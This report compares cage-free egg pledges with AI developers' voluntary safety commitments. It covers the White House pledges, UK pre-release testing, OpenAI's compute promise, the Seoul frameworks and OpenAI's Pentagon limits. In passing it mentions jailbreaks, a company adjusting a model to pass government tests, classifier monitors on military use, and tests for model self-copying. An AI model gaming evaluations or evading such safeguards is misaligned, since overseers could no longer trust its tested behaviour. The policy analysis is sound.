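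Other research by King suggests that the protection wears off. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* reports that the typical boycott has little effect on sales but damages the target's reputation. In King's study of 133 boycotts between 1990 and 2005, described by the Kellogg School of Management, about a quarter won a concession. The most admired companies were unaffected at first, but if a boycott lasted, its target's share price fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage.

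Companies often respond to a boycott by publicising their good works. McDonnell and King describe this as a way to dilute the accusation rather than refute it. The publicity also gives future campaigners more claims to check.

### Cage-free eggs and the people who count them

Over the past decade, animal welfare groups have persuaded companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, recorded the deadlines and published who had met them. Nobody did this for the 2020 emissions targets, but a few groups are now attempting it for AI developers' commitments. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a guide to research for animal advocates, says the groups confirm that a company has kept its pledge by checking its public statements, asking its suppliers or using outside audits. A company's own announcement can be enough, so the standard of proof varies.

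By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before. Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* puts the number of companies behind that figure at 1,147. Legislators deserve some of the credit, since the European Union banned the barest cages from 2012 and about ten American states have restricted them.

More than 1,000 further pledges fell due in 2025. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64% of all pledges with a deadline of 2025 or earlier. Because nearly all the older pledges had succeeded, this figure implies that companies had met only about a third of those due in 2025, although some may have complied without reporting it yet.

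Counting the companies that kept their pledges also overstates progress if the biggest buyers are furthest behind. More than half of American eggs are sold in supermarkets, and Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026) identifies supermarkets as the main group that has not kept its pledges. Nearly half of American eggs now come from cage-free farms, but most would if the large food companies had kept theirs.

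Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch owner of Food Lion, Stop & Shop and other American chains, had promised to be cage-free by the end of 2025. At the end of 2024 it moved the deadline to 2032, citing bird flu, high prices and weak demand, and did not commit to regular progress reports. Many of the largest American animal welfare groups spent the next year campaigning against it. They protested at its headquarters near Amsterdam and bought Super Bowl advertisements in New England. The Humane League, one of the groups, also flew aeroplanes with banners over the Boston Marathon.

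In March 2026 Ahold Delhaize partly gave way to campaigners. It kept the 2032 deadline but agreed to set benchmarks every two years, report its progress annually and put signs in front of cage-free eggs. Mercy For Animals' *Ahold Delhaize Announces Accountability Roadmap for Cage-Free Transition* called the deal a "victory for transparency", although the campaigners had accepted a delay in return for a pledge they could check.

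Two months later the groups turned to Kroger, which had replaced its promise of 100% cage-free eggs by 2025 with a target of 70% by 2030. In announcing its campaign, The Humane League (2026) asked for a timetable for reaching 100% and cited Ahold Delhaize and Target as good examples. Both companies were also late, with Target now aiming for 2030, but they had published plans. Campaigners have a tactical reason to praise the competitors of a company they are pressuring, but the choice suggests that they can be more patient when a company offers a credible way to check its progress.

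Kroger had not satisfied its critics by November. Animal Equality's *Kroger's reputation is on Keith's watch* (2026) urged supporters to press Keith Dailey, who helps shape the company's image, and contrasted Kroger's claim to be socially responsible with its broken pledge. King and McDonnell describe this kind of targeting.

Quietly deleting a pledge protects a company less from criticism when someone has kept a copy. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) put Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods in a "Hall of Shame" for removing their policies and missing their 2025 deadlines. In January, the Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of 84 animal protection groups, had named nine restaurant companies, including Shake Shack and Krispy Kreme, that had not shown they had met their deadlines. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues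 found no press coverage of the 320 emissions targets that disappeared.

Chick-fil-A warned ahead of its deadline that it might miss its cage-free egg pledge. The pledge runs to the end of 2026, and by April the company's website said that meeting the date was "uncertain" because of bird flu and other problems in the industry. According to Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*, the company did not disclose how much of its supply was already cage-free, so outsiders could not judge how far behind it was.

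With organised monitoring, therefore, somebody notices the breach and acts on it, which was missing for emissions targets. The pressure comes mainly from campaigners rather than from shoppers acting on their own. In one survey that Faunalytics cites, 56% of egg buyers did not know whether their supermarket had made a cage-free pledge. In another, 46% of a chain's customers said they would probably or definitely shop elsewhere if it broke such a pledge, but few shoppers can act on that unless someone tells them about the breach.

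Campaigners also cannot target every company that misses a pledge, and monitoring does not lower the cost of keeping one. The same groups track the Better Chicken Commitment, which asks companies to buy meat from slower-growing breeds kept in better conditions and raises producers' costs by 6% to 22%. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled 6% of the pledges due by 2025, and 76% of the companies that made them had not publicly reported their progress. Most of these companies have not faced a campaign comparable to the one against Ahold Delhaize.

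Staying silent probably would not have spared the egg buyers from protests. Many pledged because activists were already pressing them, and large companies often announced a pledge soon after a campaign began. A supermarket that refused to pledge in 2016 might well have faced protests then instead of a decade later. The pledges also seem to have done some good even where companies fell short. Faunalytics cites a study of 44 countries over 13 years in which each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living outside cages, after accounting for changes in the law.

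## AI pledges that outsiders could not check

Animal welfare groups can ask a supermarket's suppliers whether it buys cage-free eggs, but outsiders have no comparable way to find out how an AI company guards its models or how much computing power its safety researchers get. They have had to judge compliance with four sets of pledges from 2023 and 2024 using company documents, leaks and answers to reporters.

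### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed the following July. Among other things, they promised to have people try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models (red-teaming), protect model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish reports on what their most powerful new models could and could not do. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring whether the companies kept these commitments.

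Wang and colleagues tried to check compliance from outside. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Across 16 companies, this required 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision independently, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They disagreed on about a quarter, often because the commitments were vague, and the whole team settled those cases by discussion.

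The average score was 53%. Wang and colleagues give 54% in the conference version of the paper, and the scores listed for individual companies average 52.5%, so the discrepancy is trivial. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this commitment, but the scores it lists fit the lower figure.)

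A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show compliance, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and some of the 11 companies may have good security but keep it private to avoid helping thieves. Others develop few models of their own, so they have little to guard. Still, for each of the three indicators, at least one company published enough to pass, so others could probably disclose more without much danger.

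High scores need the same caution. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them make no models that produce either and so passed automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research seven months after it broke up its Superalignment team. Wang and colleagues did not accept press reports or leaks as evidence, so what Kahn's sources revealed about the team could not lower the company's score.

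A year after the first signatures, *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, had published *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. In it, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for reporting flaws, but excluded important safety problems such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. These programmes arguably still met the commitment because it was so loosely worded. Companies also said they had red-teamed their models but did not publish the results, so outsiders could not tell how thorough the tests had been.

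It is also unclear whether signing changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so is good marketing even without a pledge. To separate the pledge's effect from ordinary business, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, some months after making a commitment, on what they did because of it.

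The people who reacted were mostly researchers, campaigners and journalists. Some concluded that voluntary promises were not enough, but there is no sign that any company lost customers, staff or money over its score. It is also hard to be angry at a company for scoring 13% when nobody can show that it did anything wrong.

### The British testing agreement

Companies can also be blamed for a promise that a politician announced on their behalf. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let British officials test their latest models before release. About three weeks later, he told a technology conference that the companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and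 safety purposes".

Sunak's own staff had negotiated the phrase with the companies but not the technical details, and were still working out what it meant. The government asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused because other governments would then want them too. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run most of their tests through a chat interface. But a company could still watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. The two sides eventually agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and that the testers would not type in classified information.

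In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models.

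The text published that day was much weaker. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments and ten named companies and company divisions "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to do so. Governments took on most of the specific tasks, such as building the capacity to run tests. The text does not oblige any company to hand over a model or set a date for doing so. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) included statements from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute but did not promise it access. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

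The following spring, Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not giving the institute their models before release. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety repeated the accusation against OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and said only Google DeepMind had given the institute early access. Anthropic had just released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it. The newsletter described this as a strong sign that AI companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests.

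Readers then asked which commitment the companies had broken. One of the newsletter's writers replied that the companies had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific written promises. The writer changed the article's opening paragraph to make the evidence clearer. Another reader thought the supposed agreement was just the vague text from the summit.

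The companies did not make clear whether they had made a promise. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Neither denied having made a promise. They may have made one, or they may have avoided contradicting the prime minister to keep good relations with the government.

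Sunak got the credit for a landmark agreement, and critics held the companies to his description of it, much as Russian peasants blamed the landowners for falling short of what the tsar had proclaimed. A company can limit this expectation gap only by publicly correcting the politician, preferably on the same day.

The UK's AI Safety Institute knew better than anyone which companies were cooperating, but it depended on their goodwill for access, so it was unlikely to be the first to complain publicly. In its *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, the institute's chair wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, later told TIME that it was hard to avoid wanting to preserve relationships with the companies "if you’re in a purely voluntary regime".

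By January 2025 the institute had tested at least three frontier models before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Anthropic and OpenAI models came out after the two companies were accused of not sharing models, so both started sharing within months of the criticism. The criticism may have sped them up, or the arrangements may have taken that long anyway. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, reports that the institute reached agreements in 2026 with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that have given it access to models before deployment.

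The dispute seems to have done the companies little harm beyond some bad press. The Labour Party, then in opposition, had promised during the summit to make independent testing compulsory. It won the election in July 2024 but had not brought a bill to Parliament by January 2025.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team was much more specific. The company committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. "Compute" means the specialised chips that train and run AI models. One of Kahn's sources said even the team did not know how to calculate its share.

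The 20% covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled its total every year. Three years later it would have 800 units, and the promised 20 would be 2.5% of them. Anyone who heard a promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power would expect 160 units. Kahn's own headline shortened the promise to "20% of its computing power", and a group of American senators later asked OpenAI whether it still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI could therefore have delivered exactly what it wrote and still fallen short of what people expected.

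By the insiders' account, OpenAI fell far short of its pledge. The company set each team's computing budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more could request extra "flex" capacity during the quarter. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals that Kahn's sources described, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it had to set aside more ambitious ideas.

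The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and staff forced his return. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, had voted to remove Altman and never came back to work, which left the team without its most influential advocate. One source said that the shortage went back to the team's first days. If so, the company was failing to deliver soon after its announcement, and the boardroom fight does little to excuse that failure.

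daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises an investigation by the *New Yorker*, gives a later estimate that the team received 1–2% of the company's computing power. Whether that is a tenfold shortfall depends on which total is used. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled by spring 2024, 1–2% of the new total would equal 2–4% of what it had in July 2023. That is still far below 20%, but closer to the 5% that the team would have received in its first year if the 20% had been split evenly over four years. Without a published method of calculation, OpenAI could defend the 5% standard and its critics could insist on 20%.

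The shortfall became public only because people left OpenAI. Jan Leike, the team's other leader, wrote about the struggle for computing power in a series of posts after resigning in May 2024. He also urged the remaining staff to change the company's culture and told them "I am counting on you" (Goldman, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and promised to keep raising the standard of safety work. They stressed testing models already in development over theoretical work on future ones. Kahn's article appeared four days after Leike's posts. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment on the 20%.

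This case shows the most visible damage of the four. At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the months before Kahn's article. Fortune (2024) reports that by August, co-founder John Schulman and several researchers had also left OpenAI's safety work. These losses are serious for a company that competes for a small number of specialists.

It is much harder to say how many of the departures the pledge caused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly. The failed attempt to remove Altman and a general shift towards products would have troubled the same people. Staff on the team also knew about the refused requests long before the public did, so Kahn's article cannot explain why they left. The broken promise probably mattered more to them than to anyone else, because some may have joined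 the team or stayed on it expecting the chips. No published study compares OpenAI's staff losses with those of a company that underfunded safety research without promising to fund it.

### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to publish their frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a framework. By METR's count, only twelve of the eventual twenty signatories had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Mistral and Z.ai, two of the original signatories, still had no full framework when evidence collection for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ended in June 2026.

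Other parts of the commitments were harder to judge. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes a promise to assess a model's risks "as appropriate, before and during training". The companies also promised to be open about how they were carrying out their commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In those cases, they were supposed to give the details to trusted bodies such as their home governments. Each company decided for itself what was disproportionate, so outsiders could not tell whether it had a good reason for withholding information.

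The best-known dispute over the commitments concerned a late safety report. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without the report (often called a model card or system card) that usually accompanies a new model. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at Seoul. Google told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

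Google published a first, brief report within about a month of the release. This arguably satisfied the White House text, which required a report on every significant new release but did not say that the two had to appear together. Google had a weaker defence under the Seoul text, in which companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing their models' risks. Saying that no outsiders were involved would have kept that promise, but Google did not answer when reporters asked.

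Other companies had also fallen short of their pledges. Nolan and Kahn noted that OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research weeks after launching the system, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Many of these promises apply only to the most advanced models, so a company can sometimes avoid one by classifying its model as less advanced.

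On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of violating its international pledges. They wrote that the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro five months earlier "sets a dangerous precedent". The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner.

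They asked Google to define "deployment" as the moment when the public can use a model, so that it could not delay a report by calling an early public version a trial. They also wanted a fixed timetable for future safety reports, the names of the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and the dates of the tests. Meeting all of these demands would have made the pledge much easier to check.

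Google replied that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute and with outside specialists, including the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, but that the institute had received the model only after its public release. The reply provided information that had been missing since April and confirmed part of the critics' complaint. If Google had provided it when reporters first asked, the parliamentarians would have had one fewer grievance.

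The letter counts as a hostile reaction by an identifiable group, but there is little evidence that it harmed Google. Its signatories could embarrass the company but had no power to penalise it. Campaigners organised the letter, as they did the protests over cage-free eggs, and PauseAI UK would probably have criticised Google for something else if the report had been on time. The missing frameworks seem to have drawn much less attention than one late report from a famous company, even though some of the companies that had pledged to publish them were more than a year overdue.

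### The July 2026 index

By mid-2026, some companies were openly changing their promises. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, regularly grades AI developers' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause conditional on what competitors did. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

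The grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. The last column covers only the companies' safety frameworks.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
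| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The four companies that retreated from their pledges have the four best grades, both overall and for their frameworks. Of the four, only OpenAI's overall grade fell between the two editions, and Meta's rose. Even reviewers who condemned the retreat graded these companies above those that had published no framework and so had no such pledge to weaken.

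The grades don't cleanly compare companies that made pledges with those that didn't, because the higher-graded companies also test their models more and publish more about them, and the overall grade covers many things besides promises. Some companies may also have weakened their pledges before the winter edition. But the grades don't support the idea that a developer would have protected its standing with safety experts by never making a pledge.

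Poor grades are hard to interpret for the same reason as the zeros in the White House study. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek among seventeen Chinese companies that pledged in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. Its F for risk assessment may partly reflect secrecy rather than a lack of testing.

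Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. Mistral also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. Axios noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Reviewers who were more sceptical about AI danger might have cared less about the dropped promises to pause.

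Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he noted that more than half of them had taken part, when at first there had been almost no interest. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, but five had also answered for the previous edition, when the institute graded eight (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Interest had grown since the early editions but not since December, and answering a survey is a much smaller step than restoring a promise.

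### Customers, investors and legislators

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these disputes changed sales, recruitment or investment. A test like the one Jiang and colleagues ran on emissions targets would be difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the disputes broke out, and the complaints about Google coincided with the launch of a popular new product. If a company's three-day return typically differs by 3 percentage points from the return predicted from market movements, as in the earlier example, a single company's shares would have to fall by about 6 points before the drop stood out. A late safety report is unlikely to cause a drop that large for a company of Google's size.

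Customers would have to know about a broken pledge and care enough to switch to a rival with a better record. Because several leading developers fell short at about the same time, many customers would have had no obvious alternative. A business that had chosen Gemini 2.5 Pro for its abilities would also have had to give up those abilities.

The clearest change is that a voluntary practice is becoming a legal duty. As Zhang and colleagues describe, New York has followed California in requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them. Broken promises gave supporters of such laws an argument. During the Gemini dispute, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if developers kept falling short of their commitments, lawmakers would have to impose transparency rules that developers could not avoid.

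The companies' pledges may also have helped bring about these laws by showing legislators that developers could write such frameworks. Nobody has separated the two influences, and fear of AI itself may have mattered more than either. The new duties also apply to large developers that never made a pledge, so a company could not have avoided them by not pledging.

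## A pledge doubted as soon as it was made: OpenAI's limits on military use

In February 2026, OpenAI announced limits on how the American military could use its models. Users began deleting its app the next day, and some of its staff publicly criticised its deal with the military. By contrast, critics took months to build a case against most of the AI pledges of 2023 and 2024.

### From Anthropic's refusal to OpenAI's deal

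In a January 2026 memo, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that within 180 days every new Pentagon contract for AI services should allow "any lawful use" of the product. He also told officials to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, traces the dispute to this memo.

Anthropic already had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude ran on classified networks. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can decide to strike without human oversight. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its product is used for.

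On Friday 27 February, President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk", a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's position earlier that week.

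The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out three limits. The military would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI added that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, "including Anthropic's". On 2 March, OpenAI announced changes to the terms. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, and the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

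### What outsiders could not check

OpenAI published only a few paragraphs of the contract. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company said government rules barred it from releasing the rest because the system was classified. OpenAI also did not say what kind of contract it had signed. Tillipman explains that ordinary federal contracts come with a standard procedure for disputes, while the more flexible "other transaction" agreements have only the procedures the two sides negotiate. Without knowing which applied, outsiders could not tell what OpenAI could do if the Pentagon crossed a limit.

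The paragraphs that OpenAI did publish were weaker than the limits it announced.

| Announced limit | What the published contract text ruled out |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
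| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that the same rules say a human must approve |

The second term forbids nothing if no rule requires human control of a weapon. The Pentagon writes some of those rules itself, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants.

OpenAI said later changes in the law would not matter, because the contract referred to laws and policies "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that American courts would read "lawful purposes" as whatever the law allows when the military uses the system. They cite a 1996 case in which Congress had changed the rules for savings banks whose contracts required them to comply with applicable statutes and regulations. The Supreme Court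 held that such a clause required compliance with new laws too. Parties who want to fix the law at the date of signing normally write a "freezing clause", and the published text had none. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company had "intended" the wording to mean the law at signing, but an intention that the text does not express offers little protection. Bullock was less pessimistic about surveillance, because he thought that there the contract did seem to tie the Pentagon to existing interpretations of the law.

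Existing law also lets American agencies buy data about people from commercial brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyse enough of this data could amount to mass surveillance, and that no law prohibits this. Asked about this over the weekend, Mulligan said OpenAI could not stop an agency buying such data, but that the contract still banned mass domestic surveillance.

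Finally, the public cannot see what happens on a classified network. More than 560 Google employees raised this problem in an April letter about their own company's military talks. They warned that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge because these networks are cut off from the public internet, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

### OpenAI's case for enforcement

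OpenAI argued that it did not have to rely on the contract alone. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, where they might power autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run its own "safety stack", including classifiers, programs that screen requests and refuse those that seem to cross a limit. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would also be involved. The company said these measures would together let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its limits.

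Mulligan said Anthropic had relied on usage policies because its military models already ran with some safeguards reduced or removed. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thought Anthropic had expected too much from contract wording, because a technology company would always depend somewhat on how the Pentagon interpreted it.

Tillipman agrees the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection, because it can block a forbidden use as it is attempted. A contract dispute might take months or years, and cancelling the contract would come after the damage was done. But she asks what happens if the safeguards block something the contract permits as lawful. Hegseth's memo suggests the Pentagon would want those safeguards removed. Altman told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped the government would value OpenAI's models enough to tolerate a safety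 stack that annoyed it.

Even if the system works as OpenAI described, OpenAI does the checking and has a commercial interest in keeping the contract. The public would have to trust the company's account of what it saw, if it could give one.

The cloud-only rule also covers less than some people may assume. Neither company's limits rule out its models suggesting targets to a human who makes the decision. Tillipman cites a report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the American campaign in Iran.

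### How many users left, and for how long

The best-known figure comes from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February were up 295% from the day before, or nearly four times as many. The average daily change over the previous 30 days had been 9%.

The 9% average daily change is a poor baseline because daily percentage changes can average above zero even when uninstalls aren't growing. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 33% fall leaves uninstalls where they started, but the two changes average about 8%. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged about three times their level in the previous 30 days, which is a better comparison. Sensor Tower gave only percentages, so the number of users lost is unknown. One-star reviews rose 775% on the Saturday,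 but the number of Americans using the app each day was only about 2% lower than a week earlier.

Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store on 28 February, up from 124th a month earlier. It had already climbed roughly 100 places by 22 February, before the government acted against Anthropic. On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time, although ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users.

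The boycott totals come from the campaign itself, QuitGPT. It claimed more than 1.5 million participants by 2 March (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*) and 2.5 million soon afterwards. Its organisers later put the figure at 4.5 million in *Raving Against the Machine*. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

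The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, repeated a report that 700,000 people had cancelled subscriptions after the deal, without saying who had counted them. Before the deal, supporters of the boycott had already been quoting 700,000 as the number of people who had joined it.

The surge in uninstalls seems to have faded within about two months. According to Sensor Tower figures reported by Futurism, uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. ChatGPT also had many more users who could uninstall it. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* put growth in monthly users at 168% in January and 78% in April. If those are also yearly rates, uninstalls per user were roughly two to three times as high in March as a year earlier, and about 30% higher in April (2.32/1.78).

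User growth slowed over the same months, but the deal explains at most part of the slowdown. Fortune (2026) had reported in early February that ChatGPT's share of the app market was falling, while Google Gemini's had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%. OpenAI had also missed its internal target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

### The amended terms

Altman went back to the Pentagon to rework the contract, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. On 2 March he announced wording under which the military would not "intentionally" use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new terms also ruled out deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans with commercially bought data, which closed some of the gap that Jain had described. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The two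 sides had not formally signed the changes by that evening.

Altman wrote in a memo to staff, which he also posted publicly, that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement. He said the company had been trying to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Bullock called the change a significant improvement for surveillance limits but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the contract, because the government has long maintained that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally while watching foreigners. An agency could therefore gather a great deal about Americans and still claim to comply with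 the contract.

Tillipman attributes the amendment to public pressure rather than any formal legal review. On 28 February, OpenAI had said it was confident that its deal could not lead to mass surveillance. Publishing part of the contract let outsiders find a weakness, which the company then tried to fix, so the backlash probably improved the pledge.

### What people were objecting to

OpenAI announced the contract, the limits and its claim to have outdone a rival at almost the same time, just as the government was punishing that rival. The uninstall figures cannot show how much each of these contributed to the uninstalls, but some of the other evidence helps.

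The employee letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", began before OpenAI had announced any deal, so it cannot have been a response to OpenAI's pledge. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the signers asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands. The Decoder gave an early count of nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and the total eventually reached nearly 900. People who signed after the deal may have been angry with OpenAI.

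Some of Claude's gains also came too early to be a reaction to OpenAI's deal. Its US downloads rose 37% on the Friday, when the deal was at most a few hours old, and a further 51% on the Saturday. Some people were probably rewarding Anthropic for refusing, or were curious about a company in the news. Others had political reasons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) found people citing a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump.

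OpenAI can be roughly compared with Google, which reportedly signed a military deal without the protections Anthropic had wanted. Google employees opposed the deal in an April letter. In 2018, thousands of them protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company abandoned its part in the project. Military contracts can evidently provoke staff without a disputed safety pledge, though Google's workforce may differ from OpenAI's.

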